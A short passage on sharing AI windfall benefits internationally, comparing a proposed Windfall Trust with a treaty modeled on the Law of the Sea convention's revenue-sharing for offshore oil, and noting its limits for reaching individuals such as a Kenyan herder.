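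Some proposals would share the benefits internationally. The Windfall Trust that the Future of Life Institute planned would belong to all of humanity, but it could not tax anyone, so it would depend on what companies or governments chose to give. A treaty could create a firmer duty to pay. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, most countries that extract oil from their continental shelf more than 200 nautical miles offshore must eventually pay up to 7% of its value through an international body. That body shares the money among the treaty's members, with particular regard to the poorest.

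A similar treaty for AI would need the countries where the companies are based to join, and the United States has never joined the Law of the Sea convention. The convention's payments go to governments, so under an AI treaty modeled on it, the herder would have to rely on Kenya's government to pass on her share.
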